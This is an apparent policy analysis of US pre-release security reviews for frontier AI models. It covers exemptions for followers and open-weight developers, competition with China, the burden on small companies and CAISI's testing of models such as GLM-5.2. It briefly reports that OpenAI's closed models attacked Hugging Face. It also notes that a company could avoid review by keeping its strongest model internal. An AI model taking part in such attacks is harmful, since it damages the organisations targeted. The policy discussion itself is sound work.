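A review that applies only to the leaders changes the time between competing releases. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came out 62 days before Meta's Muse Spark, which had almost the same score on Epoch AI's index. If a review had delayed Opus 4.6 by 30 days and Muse Spark had been exempt, the gap would have shrunk to 32 days without Meta improving its model.

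Defenders would have lost some time too, because government testers would have had Opus 4.6 during those 30 days but banks and utilities would not. Unless the testers passed on warnings, or Anthropic submitted the model early enough to avoid a real delay, the review would have used up about half of the defenders' head start over the follower. A government that exempts followers could reduce this loss by giving trusted partners access during the review.

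A company might also profit from staying slightly behind, because many customers care more about price than about having the best model. AISI found that, on tasks both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Without cheating on the test, an American company with a similarly cheap product could keep its strongest model for its own researchers, sell one that scores a few points below the leaders' models, and never wait for a review.

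Companies are probably only modestly tempted to give up first place to avoid review, because they would lose the customers who want the best model, and a delay of up to 30 days seems minor by comparison. Many people who worry about AI would also be glad if the rule made companies a little less eager to be first. The incentive is more troubling if a company keeps its strongest model off the market but uses it heavily internally, where a release-based rule doesn't apply.

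An exempt company misses some benefits of review. Government testers may find a dangerous fault before customers do. Banks, utilities and agencies that get early access to a model also learn how to use it, and their staff get to know the developer. An exempt company might volunteer for review to get these benefits and to have a clean result to show customers.

Reviewing everyone, however, would be hardest on small developers. Suppose a review occupies ten engineers for a month. That is a quarter of the technical staff at a company with 40 engineers, but only 0.5% at a company with 2,000. The government could lighten the burden by doing more of the work itself, or by asking small companies only for access and a contact person. Exempting small companies outright would be risky. Z.ai earned only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and a few months later it released what was probably the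 most capable open-weight hacking model.

An unpredictable rule may be worse for the leaders than the delay. Martijn Rasser complains that uncertainty is concentrated on a handful of closed developers, but followers face it too. A company two months behind the leaders might be exempt for one release and covered for the next, and because the framework is secret, it might not know which until it asked.

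Publishing the rule would remove some of that uncertainty, and a law would remove more, because an administration could not change it from one month to the next. But neither would make the burden equal. If Congress wrote the reported exemptions into law, OpenAI and Anthropic would know the rules but would still have to wait while some of their competitors launched.

### Open-weight developers and the contest with China

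The exemption for open-weight models is probably meant to help the United States compete with China, according to AFP. President Trump has said he does not want restrictions to leave American companies in second place. If American open-weight developers had to wait for a review and Chinese developers did not, customers who want a downloadable model would have another reason to choose a Chinese one.

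Open-weight models also have advantages that are worth protecting. AISI, which is hardly careless about the dangers, lists several:

- An organization can run the model privately, so that no data goes back to the developer.
- Users can adapt the model to a particular task.
- The developer can't change or withdraw a model that others have built on.
- Researchers can do some kinds of safety work only if they have the weights.

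Defenders benefit from this too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's closed models attacked it, The Next Web reported. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thought this was overstated and said that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities." Delangue is right that defenders need strong models, but some could use a closed one through a trusted-partner program. Attackers who can't get into such a program gain more from an open release than those defenders do.

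The argument about China is weaker for the leaders' closed models, since the framework covers those anyway. The Blaze (2026) warned that 30-day pauses would give China time to overtake the United States. It still leaned toward supporting the reviews, arguing that Chinese developers had mostly copied American companies and would slow down when the Americans did. If that is true, delaying an American leader does little to help China catch up. But if Chinese companies can advance on their own, the delay helps China more, and so does any rule that discourages American open-weight developers.

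Z.ai chose to wait two weeks before releasing GLM-5.3's weights, about half the length of the longest American review, without any request from the US government. A short delay is therefore not obviously ruinous for an open-weight developer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary precautions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before they can use the strongest hacking models. It concludes that the release gave both sides of the open-weight debate something to cite as support.

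The government could keep most of the benefit with a narrower exemption, which would cover an American open-weight model unless it was clearly better than the best open-weight model already available from any country. A model that is no better at hacking than GLM-5.3 gives attackers little that they can't already download, so delaying it would protect almost nobody. A model well above GLM-5.3 would give them new capabilities, and nobody could withdraw it after its release.

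Under that rule, the line would rise whenever a Chinese company released a stronger model, so American developers would have to wait only before releasing a model clearly better than the best Chinese one. The government would have to test Chinese models regularly to keep the line up to date, but CAISI has already been doing that.

A review would also have to lead to a decision that an open-weight developer can act on. Adding a filter does little if users can remove it. The developer could delay the release to give software companies time to fix their products, release a weaker version, or offer the model only through its own service. These choices are a greater burden than adding a filter to a closed product, so a company that made them would deserve to know beforehand what evidence the government would use.

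### Testing an exempt company anyway

The government may still test models from a company outside the White House framework. xAI has an agreement with CAISI, and it is unclear whether Meta does. CAISI tests for biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking, so an exempt company with an agreement could get broader testing than the June order's cyber test requires for a leading company. But CAISI would choose how much time to spend on it, and the company could end the agreement.

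CAISI can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on servers it controlled, and its report is dated July 8, 2026, about three weeks after the model's release. CAISI could also test the public version of a follower's closed model without an agreement by paying for access like any other customer, if the company's terms allowed it.

Such tests are more useful when the follower's model is closed. Meta could still fix weak filters in Muse Spark a few weeks after launch, but when CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks, people had already been downloading the model for three weeks.
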